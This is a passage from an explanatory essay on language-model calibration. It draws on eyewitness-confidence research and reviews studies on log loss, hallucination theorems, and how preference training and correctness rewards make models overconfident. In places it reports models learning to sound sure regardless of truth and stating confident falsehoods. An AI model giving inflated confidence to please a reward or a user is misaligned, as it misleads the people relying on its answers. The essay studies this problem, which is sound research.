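1. **Confidence formed before contaminating influences is informative.** To test this, a researcher asks each question in a new conversation, gives no hint about the answer, and takes the confidence signal before anyone replies. Right answers should get clearly higher confidence than wrong ones, so an AUROC of 0.5 or less would refute the prediction. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports a result of this kind. Stated confidence in four model families had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so invented answers usually carried more confidence than correct ones. Someone could reply that training had already contaminated those models. But that reply would work against any unwelcome result, so researchers need to decide what counts as contamination before they run the test.

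2. **Low confidence warns of error even under poor conditions.** After misleading feedback or a leading question, answers with low confidence should still be wrong more often than the model's other answers. If they are right just as often, the prediction is false. Most of them don't have to be wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time at high confidence and 70% of the time at low confidence, the low-confidence answers are six times as likely to be wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gives users similar advice: when a chatbot admits to low confidence, "it's a good sign that its answer cannot be trusted".

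3. **Approval, repetition or ownership after an answer raises confidence without raising accuracy, and more for wrong answers.** Ownership here means that the conversation presents the answer as the model's own. The researcher has to give approval regardless of whether the answer is right, because praise from someone who knows the truth is real evidence. The first half of the prediction fails if confidence doesn't rise, or if accuracy rises with it. The second half fails if right answers gain as much as wrong ones. Percentage points can mislead here, since an answer at 95% has little room to rise. Adding 1 to the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), takes a right answer from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 60% to 80%. The wrong answer gains far more points, but the order is unchanged. Researchers therefore need to check whether AUROC falls too.

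4. **Training that rewards sounding sure, whatever the truth, weakens the link between confidence and accuracy.** Suppose that training penalises a model by the Brier score but adds a bonus of *b* times its reported confidence. If an answer is right with probability *q*, the report that earns the most is no longer *q* but *q* + *b*/2, up to a maximum of 1. With *b* = 0.4, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 70%, and every answer with a chance of 80% or more gets 100%. Calibration suffers first, and discrimination suffers once many answers share the top value. The prediction fails if a model keeps both after training with such a reward. It also fails if the same training without the bonus does as much damage, because the reward for sureness is then not the cause. Witness research gives little support here. Its nearest equivalent is preparing a witness for cross-examination.

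5. **Evidence that favours one wrong answer produces confident errors.** *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) gives a recent human example. It tested lineups with an innocent person who closely resembled the culprit, found by searching a photo gallery. The lookalike from a gallery of 24,000 images drew more mistaken identifications, and the people who made them were surer. For a model, a popular misconception in the training text or a false document in the prompt could play the lookalike's part. The prediction fails if errors of this kind carry no more confidence than other errors.

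Testing the fifth prediction with sampling agreement risks circularity, because a model that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten has 90% agreement on that error by definition. Researchers can avoid this by choosing misleading questions without looking at the model's answers, for example from lists of common misconceptions.

Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, found an extreme form of the effect in people. Across 16 experiments with two-option questions, people were more confident when right on questions that most people got right, but more confident when wrong on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concluded that confidence usually tracks accuracy because most questions favour the right answer, not because people have a general ability to detect their errors. A model could therefore pass an ordinary test of the first prediction because it gets most of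 the questions right, yet fail badly on misleading ones. An overall AUROC would hide this failure, so researchers should also report AUROC for misleading questions alone.

### Counterparts to the lineup safeguards

In 1990 Wells and Luus compared a police lineup to an experiment, with the officer as experimenter and the witness as participant. Wixted and Wells use this comparison to explain the safeguards, which are mostly ordinary precautions against guessing and hints. These safeguards don't depend much on how human memory works, so they are easier to apply to a model than findings about memory.

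| Lineup safeguard | What it prevents | Possible counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| One suspect among fillers | A guess that always lands on a suspect | Ask for confidence in several plausible answers, not just the one the model gave |
| The suspect does not stand out | A choice made only by comparison with poor alternatives | Make the wrong options as plausible as the right one, and remove wording that favours any of them |
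| Warning that the offender may be absent | Pressure to choose someone | Allow "I don't know" or "none of these" |
| An officer who does not know the suspect | Hints about the expected choice | Use a questioner who does not reveal the expected answer, and shuffle the options |
| Immediate record of confidence | Changes caused by later feedback | Save the confidence signal with the first answer, before anyone comments |

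The alternatives have to be plausible. Charman, Wells and Joy found in 2011 that adding fillers who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they picked an innocent person who resembled him. Absurd options in a multiple-choice question might also raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer.

Asking about every option can also expose inflated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked models separately how likely each of four options was to be right. Only one option was right, so the four figures should add up to 100%, which anyone can check without knowing the answer. For the chat version of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, the figures had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.71. Since only a quarter of the options were right, underconfidence can account for at most 0.25 of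 that error. The model's confidence in the four options must therefore have added up to at least 185% on average.

Hiding the expected answer is easier with a model than with a witness. A program can send every question in the same words, with no nods or changes of tone. The text can still reveal the expected answer, for example if the program sends "Are you sure?" only after mistakes.

The accuracy figure of about 97% for highly confident witnesses leaves out choices of fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. A language model's user can't set aside wrong answers in this way, so the fairer comparison is the figure of about 85% from Brewer and Wells's experiment, which counts filler choices as errors.

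Good conditions may also be rare in practice. *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness*, a reply to Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, raises this concern about police cases. The concern probably applies to chatbots too, since users often reveal the answer they expect.

### Where the comparison fails

**A chatbot gives users no first report from before post-training.** Jennifer Thompson was hesitant before the police encouraged her, and a record made at the time would have shown it. Post-training shapes a chatbot's answers, and how sure they sound, before any user sees them. The base model is the closest equivalent to the earlier witness, but post-training changes more than confidence. In the six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, the post-trained version was worse calibrated than its base model but also more accurate, by 3.7 percentage points on average.

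This weakens the first prediction more than the others. Researchers can test the full prediction on base models. For a chatbot, it can only mean that confidence is more informative before a particular conversation has influenced it than afterward. Even that earlier confidence may be a poor guide to whether the chatbot's answers are right.

**A researcher can ask a model the same question again without the model remembering its first answer.** A witness cannot forget a lineup, so researchers want police to test her only once. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability of each choice. Then they asked again, sometimes showing the first answer and sometimes replacing it with "xx". They never showed the models their confidence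 scores, and when they hid the first answer, the models had no record of their choice either. The paper calls this "something impossible in human participants".

The third prediction is easier to test on models than on people, because the researcher can compare the same model's answers to the same question with and without approving feedback. It is also less alarming for models, because a user can remove the effect of feedback by starting a new conversation, whereas feedback permanently changed what Thompson remembered about her own certainty. If a developer uses the feedback for further training, however, it changes the model itself.

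**Outside influence can lower a model's confidence as well as raise it.** The second prediction depends on contamination mostly raising confidence, as it does in witnesses. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed with them. If a mistaken user can lower a model's confidence in a right answer by objecting to it, low confidence may only be a sign that someone objected, and the second prediction is safest for answers that nobody has challenged.

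**A model's stated confidence is text that it learned to produce.** In the theory that Wixted and Wells use, a witness's confidence depends on how strongly a face matches her memory. A model produces "90%" as it produces any other words, so the number may not depend on how likely the answer is to be right. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models roles to play. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was similar.

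The first two predictions could therefore hold for answer probability and fail for stated confidence, so a failure in one signal does not refute a prediction for the others. Sampling agreement may be the signal closest to human confidence, if Koriat's theory is right that people base their confidence on how consistently an answer comes to mind.

**Every copy of a model can repeat the same error.** If five witnesses are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one model with the same error rate, given the same question, could all be wrong almost one time in ten. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) repeated its tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five times, and fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time.

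People also share errors, so the difference is one of degree. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired people's answers and took the more confident answer from each pair. This improved results on questions most people got right and worsened them on questions most people got wrong. Shared errors make the fifth prediction more important for models and limit the second, because low confidence cannot warn of a mistake that every copy makes with high confidence. They also limit the first prediction for sampling agreement, because that agreement can be uncontaminated and still reflect a repeated mistake.

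**Witness research compares people, while most research on models compares questions.** In a typical lineup experiment, many people each make one decision about the same culprit, and their confidence varies partly because some remember him better. A test of a language model usually puts hundreds of different questions to one model, so a signal can do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

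Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) pointed out that eyewitness researchers had compared confident people with hesitant people, but had not tested whether one person's confident statements were more accurate than her hesitant ones. When they tested this with 96 people who had watched a crime, the correlation was about as weak within a person as between people. Correlations can understate how much confidence indicates about accuracy, but the two comparisons may still give different results. Roediger, Wixted and Desoto, in *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, reviewed several methods of comparison and found that the correlation could be positive, zero or negative. Strong results for witnesses therefore give limited support to the first two predictions, which are mostly about different answers from one model.

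Comparing different models would be more like a lineup experiment, but models may use the confidence scale differently. In the delayed memory test by Ranjan and colleagues, the model's identity predicted confidence far better than anything else the researchers measured. After they accounted for the model and the conditions, whether an answer was right did not predict confidence. If one model reports 90% and another 70%, the first is not necessarily more likely to be right.

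## Why pretraining can make confidence match accuracy

Base models are the fairest test of whether confidence is informative before outside influences change it, because developers have not yet trained them to please anyone. There is also a mathematical reason to expect their confidence to match their accuracy, since the pretraining score is best, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

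### Log loss

That score is the log loss. For each token of the training text, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token when predicting it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose that a passage continues with "Jefferson" 70% of the time and with "Adams" otherwise. If the model gives "Jefferson" a probability *p* and "Adams" the rest, its average loss is

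$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, the expected log loss is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. The minimum is at 0.7, the true probability. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. The Brier penalty for one answer never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit.

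This does not yet explain calibration in real models. A real model never reaches the lowest possible loss, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether an imperfect model will be overconfident or underconfident. Log loss also applies to individual tokens, whereas people want to know about whole answers, which can contain many tokens and be worded in many ways.

### Early findings on multiple-choice questions

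Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, where one token can be the whole answer. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained five solved examples. Changing the format by replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

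They did not expect the same result for free answers, where different wordings of one answer compete for probability.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charted GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was less well calibrated. A loss of ability is unlikely to be the reason, since the report also found that the two versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

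### Grouping answers by meaning

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes next-token calibration, which concerns the next piece of text, from semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues try to explain why base models have semantic calibration when their training rewards only next-token calibration.

The confidence signal here is sampling agreement, the share of 50 answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. Accuracy is how often that group's answer is right, so it is the accuracy of a vote among 50 attempts.

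Their explanation starts with a model that, on some set of questions, puts 70% of its probability on its top answer but is right only 60% of the time. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the 70% might consist of 50% for "Paris", 15% for "It's Paris" and 5% for a full sentence. Multiplying each of these by 6/7, and the probability of every other answer by 4/3, would bring Paris down to 60% without changing how the model words its answers. If the model made this change on all such questions, the part of its loss that depends on the top answer's total probability would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. Pretraining searches for changes that lower the loss, so if a model has this error, the search has missed an easy one.

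### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues turn the example into an argument with three steps, and they have a full proof of only one.

**Calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left.** This is the proved step. Consider any rule that raises or lowers the probability of the favourite answer, in all its wordings, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence *c*. Call the amount τ(*c*), measured on a logarithmic scale. As the rule begins to take effect, the loss changes at the rate

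$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - \text{accuracy at } c)\bigr].$$

If confidence differs from accuracy at some confidence level, a rule that moves confidence slightly toward accuracy at that level reduces the loss. The rate at which a small adjustment changes the loss is zero for every rule only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. Because the log loss is convex, a larger adjustment can't help if a small one doesn't.

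The proof also covers models that are only nearly calibrated. If the best available rule would reduce the loss by *g*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most √(*g*/2). In the example, *g* is about 0.023, so the gap can be at most 10.6 percentage points, and the actual gap is 10.

**The argument assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn.** An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports a weaker version: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments can improve a somewhat larger network trained to the lowest possible loss. Real training is not guaranteed to reach that loss, but the assumption requires only that no easily learned improvement remains.

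Whether confidence matches accuracy also depends on when developers stop training. Language model developers usually stop before the loss on text held out from training starts to rise, while image classifier developers often care only about the share of correct labels and keep training after the loss on held-out images has started to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues use this difference to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

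**The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer.** A language model writes one token at a time, so to make a Paris-type answer less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. To do that, it must estimate how likely each possible beginning is to lead to "Paris".

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that such estimates are sufficient to carry out the adjustment. If *g* now stands for the chance that an answer starting with a given token will end up in the favourite group, the new probability of that token is proportional to

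$$\text{old probability} \times \bigl(1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g\bigr).$$

Lowering the probability of Paris from 70% to 60% requires a factor *e*^τ of about 0.64. The first token "Paris" always leads to the favourite answer, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. "Rome" never does, so its factor is 1. "The" could begin a sentence about either city, and if it leads to Paris 70% of the time, its factor is 0.75. The model then rescales the results to add up to 1.

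A small addition to the network could do this calculation, but the claim that training would find such an addition is still a conjecture and not part of the proof.

The model only has to predict which answer it will give, and it can do this without being able to identify the correct one. For example, it might assign 60% to Paris and 40% to Rome and still be calibrated. A model can plausibly predict its answer to a question about a capital city. This is much less plausible for a mathematics problem that it solves in writing, because the answer depends on working that it hasn't done yet.

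### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models, which are models post-trained to follow requests. Most came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, which has school-level word problems in mathematics;
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level mathematics;
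- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions;
- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen because earlier GPT models found them hard.

Each prompt included five solved examples and asked for either a word or phrase or a full sentence. Some mathematics prompts instead asked for written-out reasoning before the answer. The combinations produced more than 650 experiments. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed form of expected calibration error (ECE).

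Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every experiment, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This differs from what Kadavath and colleagues found, but they measured the probability a model gave to the letter of a multiple-choice answer, rather than how often its free-form answers agreed.

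Results for Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how much calibration error can differ across the other conditions. Lower values are better.

| Version | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 is possible only if the model gives almost the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. The test may have caused part of this error, because Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for one word, and the researchers discarded replies that were too long. But the instruction-tuned model also did far worse than its base model with full sentences.

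The chat format could also contribute to such differences. Nakkiran and colleagues put the examples for instruction-tuned models into each model's chat format, but used plain text for base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that earlier work had tested tuned models only in chat format, so it could not separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

A comparison of three models built from Mistral-7B avoids much of this problem. The first is the base model. Developers trained the second further on example conversations, again using log loss. For the third, they added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers people or another model preferred, and which does not use a proper scoring rule for answers. The third model was much worse calibrated than the other two. Since the second and third are both chat models, the difference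 between them probably comes from the type of training rather than the format.

Base models were underconfident after reasoning at length on both mathematics datasets. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 attempts was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the attempts agreed on it. For example, if 30 attempts at every question reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, confidence is 60% but the most common answer is right 100% of the time.

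This result depends on scoring the answer chosen by vote. In this example, a single attempt will be right 60% of the time, which exactly matches the agreement. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

Calibration could survive reasoning or preference training even though the theory's argument no longer applies, so poor results in those settings are weak evidence for the theory. A better test is whether a model can predict its own answers before producing them. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The add-on saw only the question and had to predict the distribution of final answers that the model gave over 50 attempts.

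They did this for all three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the add-on came close to the true spread, the original model was also well calibrated. The add-on did badly in the reasoning cases and for the smallest model answering in full sentences, and calibration was poor there too. That last case involved no reasoning, which suggests that foresight matters and not just the absence of reasoning. However, there were only 15 cases, all from one model family and one dataset.

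### How far calibration helps to find errors

The theory concerns calibration, but the first prediction also requires right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones on average. Calibration guarantees this as long as confidence varies, because answers given 90% confidence are right more often than answers given 50%. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how much it varies. A calibrated model's AUROC is 0.83 if its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but only 0.58 if it is spread evenly from 60% to 80%.

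Calibration is also an average over a set of questions. Suppose a model answers 50 history questions and 50 chemistry questions, all with 80% confidence, and gets 45 of the history questions and 35 of the chemistry questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set but overconfident on chemistry. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should remove this error too if the model can easily tell the two subjects apart, because it can then learn a separate adjustment for each. The error is more likely to remain in groups of questions that the model can't recognise.

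**Unfamiliar questions.** The theory strictly applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to hold for ordinary datasets because pretraining covers so much text, but they expect that it may fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the models could see the answer options. That result doesn't show whether agreement between free answers would be as well calibrated.

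Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. When models trained on trivia were tested on arithmetic, code and story completion, their predictions still helped to separate questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. This is only indirect evidence about a base model's own probabilities, because the predictions came from extra training.

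Log loss trains a model to match its training text, whether or not the text is true. If 80% of passages on a subject repeat a misconception, the model minimizes its loss by giving the misconception a probability of 80%.

Sampling agreement is usually measured with one wording of a question, and another wording might produce a different spread of answers. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared asking the same question six times with asking six paraphrases once each. For example, they rephrased "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Using paraphrases made the uncertainty measure better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They call this an improvement in calibration, but the metric they used, AUROC, measures discrimination.

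### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model with calibrated probabilities will often hallucinate, meaning state plausible falsehoods, about arbitrary facts. These are facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose a training collection has ten documents, each truthfully reporting one lunch. Five describe the same famous lunch, three describe another, and two each describe a private lunch that no other document mentions. So 20% of the documents contain a fact that appears only once. A standard statistical estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, therefore puts the chance that the next document will report a lunch not in the collection at about 20%. If many facts have appeared only once, many others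 have probably not appeared yet.

A model that predicts new documents well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never seen. If it gave them none, they would turn up in new text more often than its probabilities implied, and it would be miscalibrated. But the model cannot tell which unseen lunches took place, and vastly more combinations of person, food, place and day never happened than did. When it generates an unseen lunch, that lunch is almost certainly false, so about 20% of its statements are false even though everything in its training text was true.

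Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate. For *n* documents, the theorem in its simplest form guarantees, with a probability of at least 99%, that

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 million documents, the last term is below 0.001. The term before it is tiny for lunches but large for birthdays. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so this term alone would be 0.82 and the guarantee would usually be useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version that covers birthdays and allows for questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthday facts in a large training set appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

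The 2023 theorem also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. This is unrealistic for statements about what someone ate for lunch if that person eats the same lunch every day. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without the part of this assumption about how often facts appear in text, the guarantee weakens as the training collection grows, until it guarantees nothing.

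"Calibration" means something different here than in Nakkiran and colleagues' work. Kalai and Vempala compare how often a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in real text. The 2025 paper uses a simpler check, comparing how much real text and how much generated text the model assigns a probability above a single threshold. It gives a similar reason to expect calibration after pretraining. If the two amounts differ, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the log loss.

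The theorem does not imply that a model must make errors about facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the titles of well-known books, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented book references must have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. Kalai and colleagues add that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could output "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinate. This program would not be calibrated in their sense, because it would no longer imitate the training text.

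Repeating the question can help expose this kind of falsehood. A calibrated model that has no information about someone's birthday should spread its probability over the whole year, so its answers will rarely agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March, depending on the date format), then 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, and the disagreement between them was a sign that the model was guessing.

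## How post-training separates confidence from accuracy

Pretraining scores a model on how well its probabilities match real text. Post-training scores it on other things, such as whether people prefer its answer to another or whether its final answer is right. A model can do well on these even if its confidence is a poor match for its accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect on six open models released in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and used the answer probability as the confidence signal. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in chat format, to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the format.

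| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain prompt) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
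| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six tuned models were more accurate than their base versions but worse calibrated. Qwen3 30B gained less than two percentage points of accuracy, while its calibration error more than tripled. Gemma 3 4B ended up about as poorly calibrated as a model that gives every answer 100% confidence and gets 58% of them right. On average, post-training added 0.131 to the expected calibration error (ECE) and the chat format added only another 0.027, so the format explains little of the increase.

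These tuned models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison can't show which kind was responsible. Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models, because their base versions are not public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence about causes therefore comes from small open models.

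### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives extra points for sounding sure, the language model learns to sound sure.

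In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for such a bias with RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers, using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. In two of the comparisons, the answers were identical except for this line. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model whose probabilities can serve as reward scores.

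| Comparison | Choice counted | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer against worse, no confidence shown | Better answer | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer, high against low confidence | High confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer, high against low confidence | High confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Better answer with low confidence against worse with high | Better answer | 41% | 64% |

A good reward model would score better answers higher when they state high confidence and worse answers higher when they state low confidence. ArmoRM favored high confidence in both cases, by 2,884 to 89 for the better answers and by 2,598 to 374 for the worse ones. Without confidence scores, it picked the worse answer in 231 of 2,968 comparisons (8%). When the worse answer had the higher confidence score, it picked that answer in 1,754 of 2,952 (59%). Tulu 2 DPO had the same bias, but much weaker.

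The worse answer in a pair is not always false, so this tests quality more than truth. A numeric confidence score is also only a rough proxy for confident prose. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally contain no confidence scores, so human raters are unlikely to have taught this preference directly.

They also compared language models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the earlier versions spread their stated confidence over much of the scale from 0 to 10, while the later versions mostly used the top of it. That alone doesn't prove that the reward model caused the change. As better evidence, they trained a version of Llama 3 8B with a corrected reward model. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, its ECE was 6.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This is the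 kind of comparison needed to test the fourth prediction, between similar training with and without a reward for sureness, and the result supports the prediction with respect to calibration.

### How preference training concentrates probability

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why this disturbs calibration even though DPO, like pretraining, uses a log loss. For each pair, the loss is

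$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(\text{preferred answer})}{r(\text{other answer})}\right),$$

where *r* is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before this training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The quantity that this loss calibrates is the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to the other. It does not calibrate the probability that the model will write that answer.

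Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out equally likely to write either. The average loss is lowest when σ(…) equals 0.7, which requires β times the logarithm to be about 0.85. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the logarithm has to be about 8.5, so A must become roughly 4,800 times as likely as B. The model would then choose A over B 99.98% of the time, although 30% of people prefer B. If the data hold only one vote on the pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the ratio grows, so training always pushes the ratio up, though it normally stops early.

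Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term "preference collapse" for a model favouring the answer people prefer more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. The four models they tested, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.14 and 0.20. But they chose these models partly because they were badly calibrated, and they found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

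Temperature scaling, a simple correction, removed about half of the calibration error. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% become about 77%, 8%, 8% and 8%. The top option stays the same, so the correction doesn't change the model's answers. After Xiao and colleagues fitted the constant, the ECEs were between 0.06 and 0.11, which suggests that much of the error came from the scale of the raw scores. The correction was less dependable on a test that they had not used to fit the constant, where the ECE of one model, OLMo 2 7B, fell only from 0.133 to 0.116.

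### Rewards for correct final answers

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so the model gets no reward for expressing doubt.

This changes the best probabilities as well as the wording. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, and suppose that "Jefferson" is right for 60% of them and "Adams" for the other 40%. Log loss would lead the model to give Jefferson a probability of 60%. If the model instead earns a point for each correct answer and gives Jefferson a probability *p*, its average reward is

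$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p .$$

This is highest at *p* = 1, so the model gets the most reward by always answering "Jefferson". Its answer probability and sampling agreement are then both 100%, although it is right only 60% of the time. If Jefferson were right for 90% of the questions, the best probability would still be 100%. Training to completion would therefore destroy discrimination too, because strong and weak answers would all have the same confidence. Training that stops earlier can preserve the order, because the reward raises the probability faster in the 90% case.

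To earn the maximum reward, a model must give no probability to wrong responses, but it can spread its probability over several correct ones. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they state that the best possible model gives all its probability to a single correct response. Certainty is justified on a question that the model has learned to solve. According to Ma and colleagues, the harm comes on new questions, where the model can stay just as certain without being right.

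They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, by training it further on mathematics problems. Its average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and the ECE of that signal fell from 0.31 to 0.26. (These are averages of the five results. The paper's own summary row gives 0.248 for the second ECE, which doesn't match them.)

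Calibration improved by the usual measure because the model became more accurate. The claim that it became more overconfident rests on a second measure, which counts only the bins where confidence is too high. That measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. It is weak evidence because its value for token probabilities is larger than the ECE, which should be impossible under the paper's own formula.

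### Whether the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues also argue that adding a calibration term to the same reward creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Their proof concerns an overconfident model whose right responses tend to carry more confidence than its wrong ones. Training such a model for accuracy moves probability towards the right responses, which raises average confidence, while training it for calibration has to lower average confidence. The two gradients, the directions of adjustment that improve each goal fastest, therefore work against each other.

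The proof assumes that the accuracy that confidence should match is fixed, but training changes it. Suppose that right responses have 95% confidence and wrong ones 85%, and that 60% of responses are right. Average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points above accuracy. If training makes 70% of responses right, average confidence rises to 92%, but the gap shrinks to 22 points. If each response's confidence stays the same, moving probability from wrong responses to right ones cannot widen this gap, because average confidence cannot rise by more than accuracy does.

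The argument still explains why rewarding accuracy won't lower confidence. There is also some practical evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In the same mathematics tests, two methods that trained for both together produced models about one and three percentage points less accurate than ordinary training did.

### The incentive to guess

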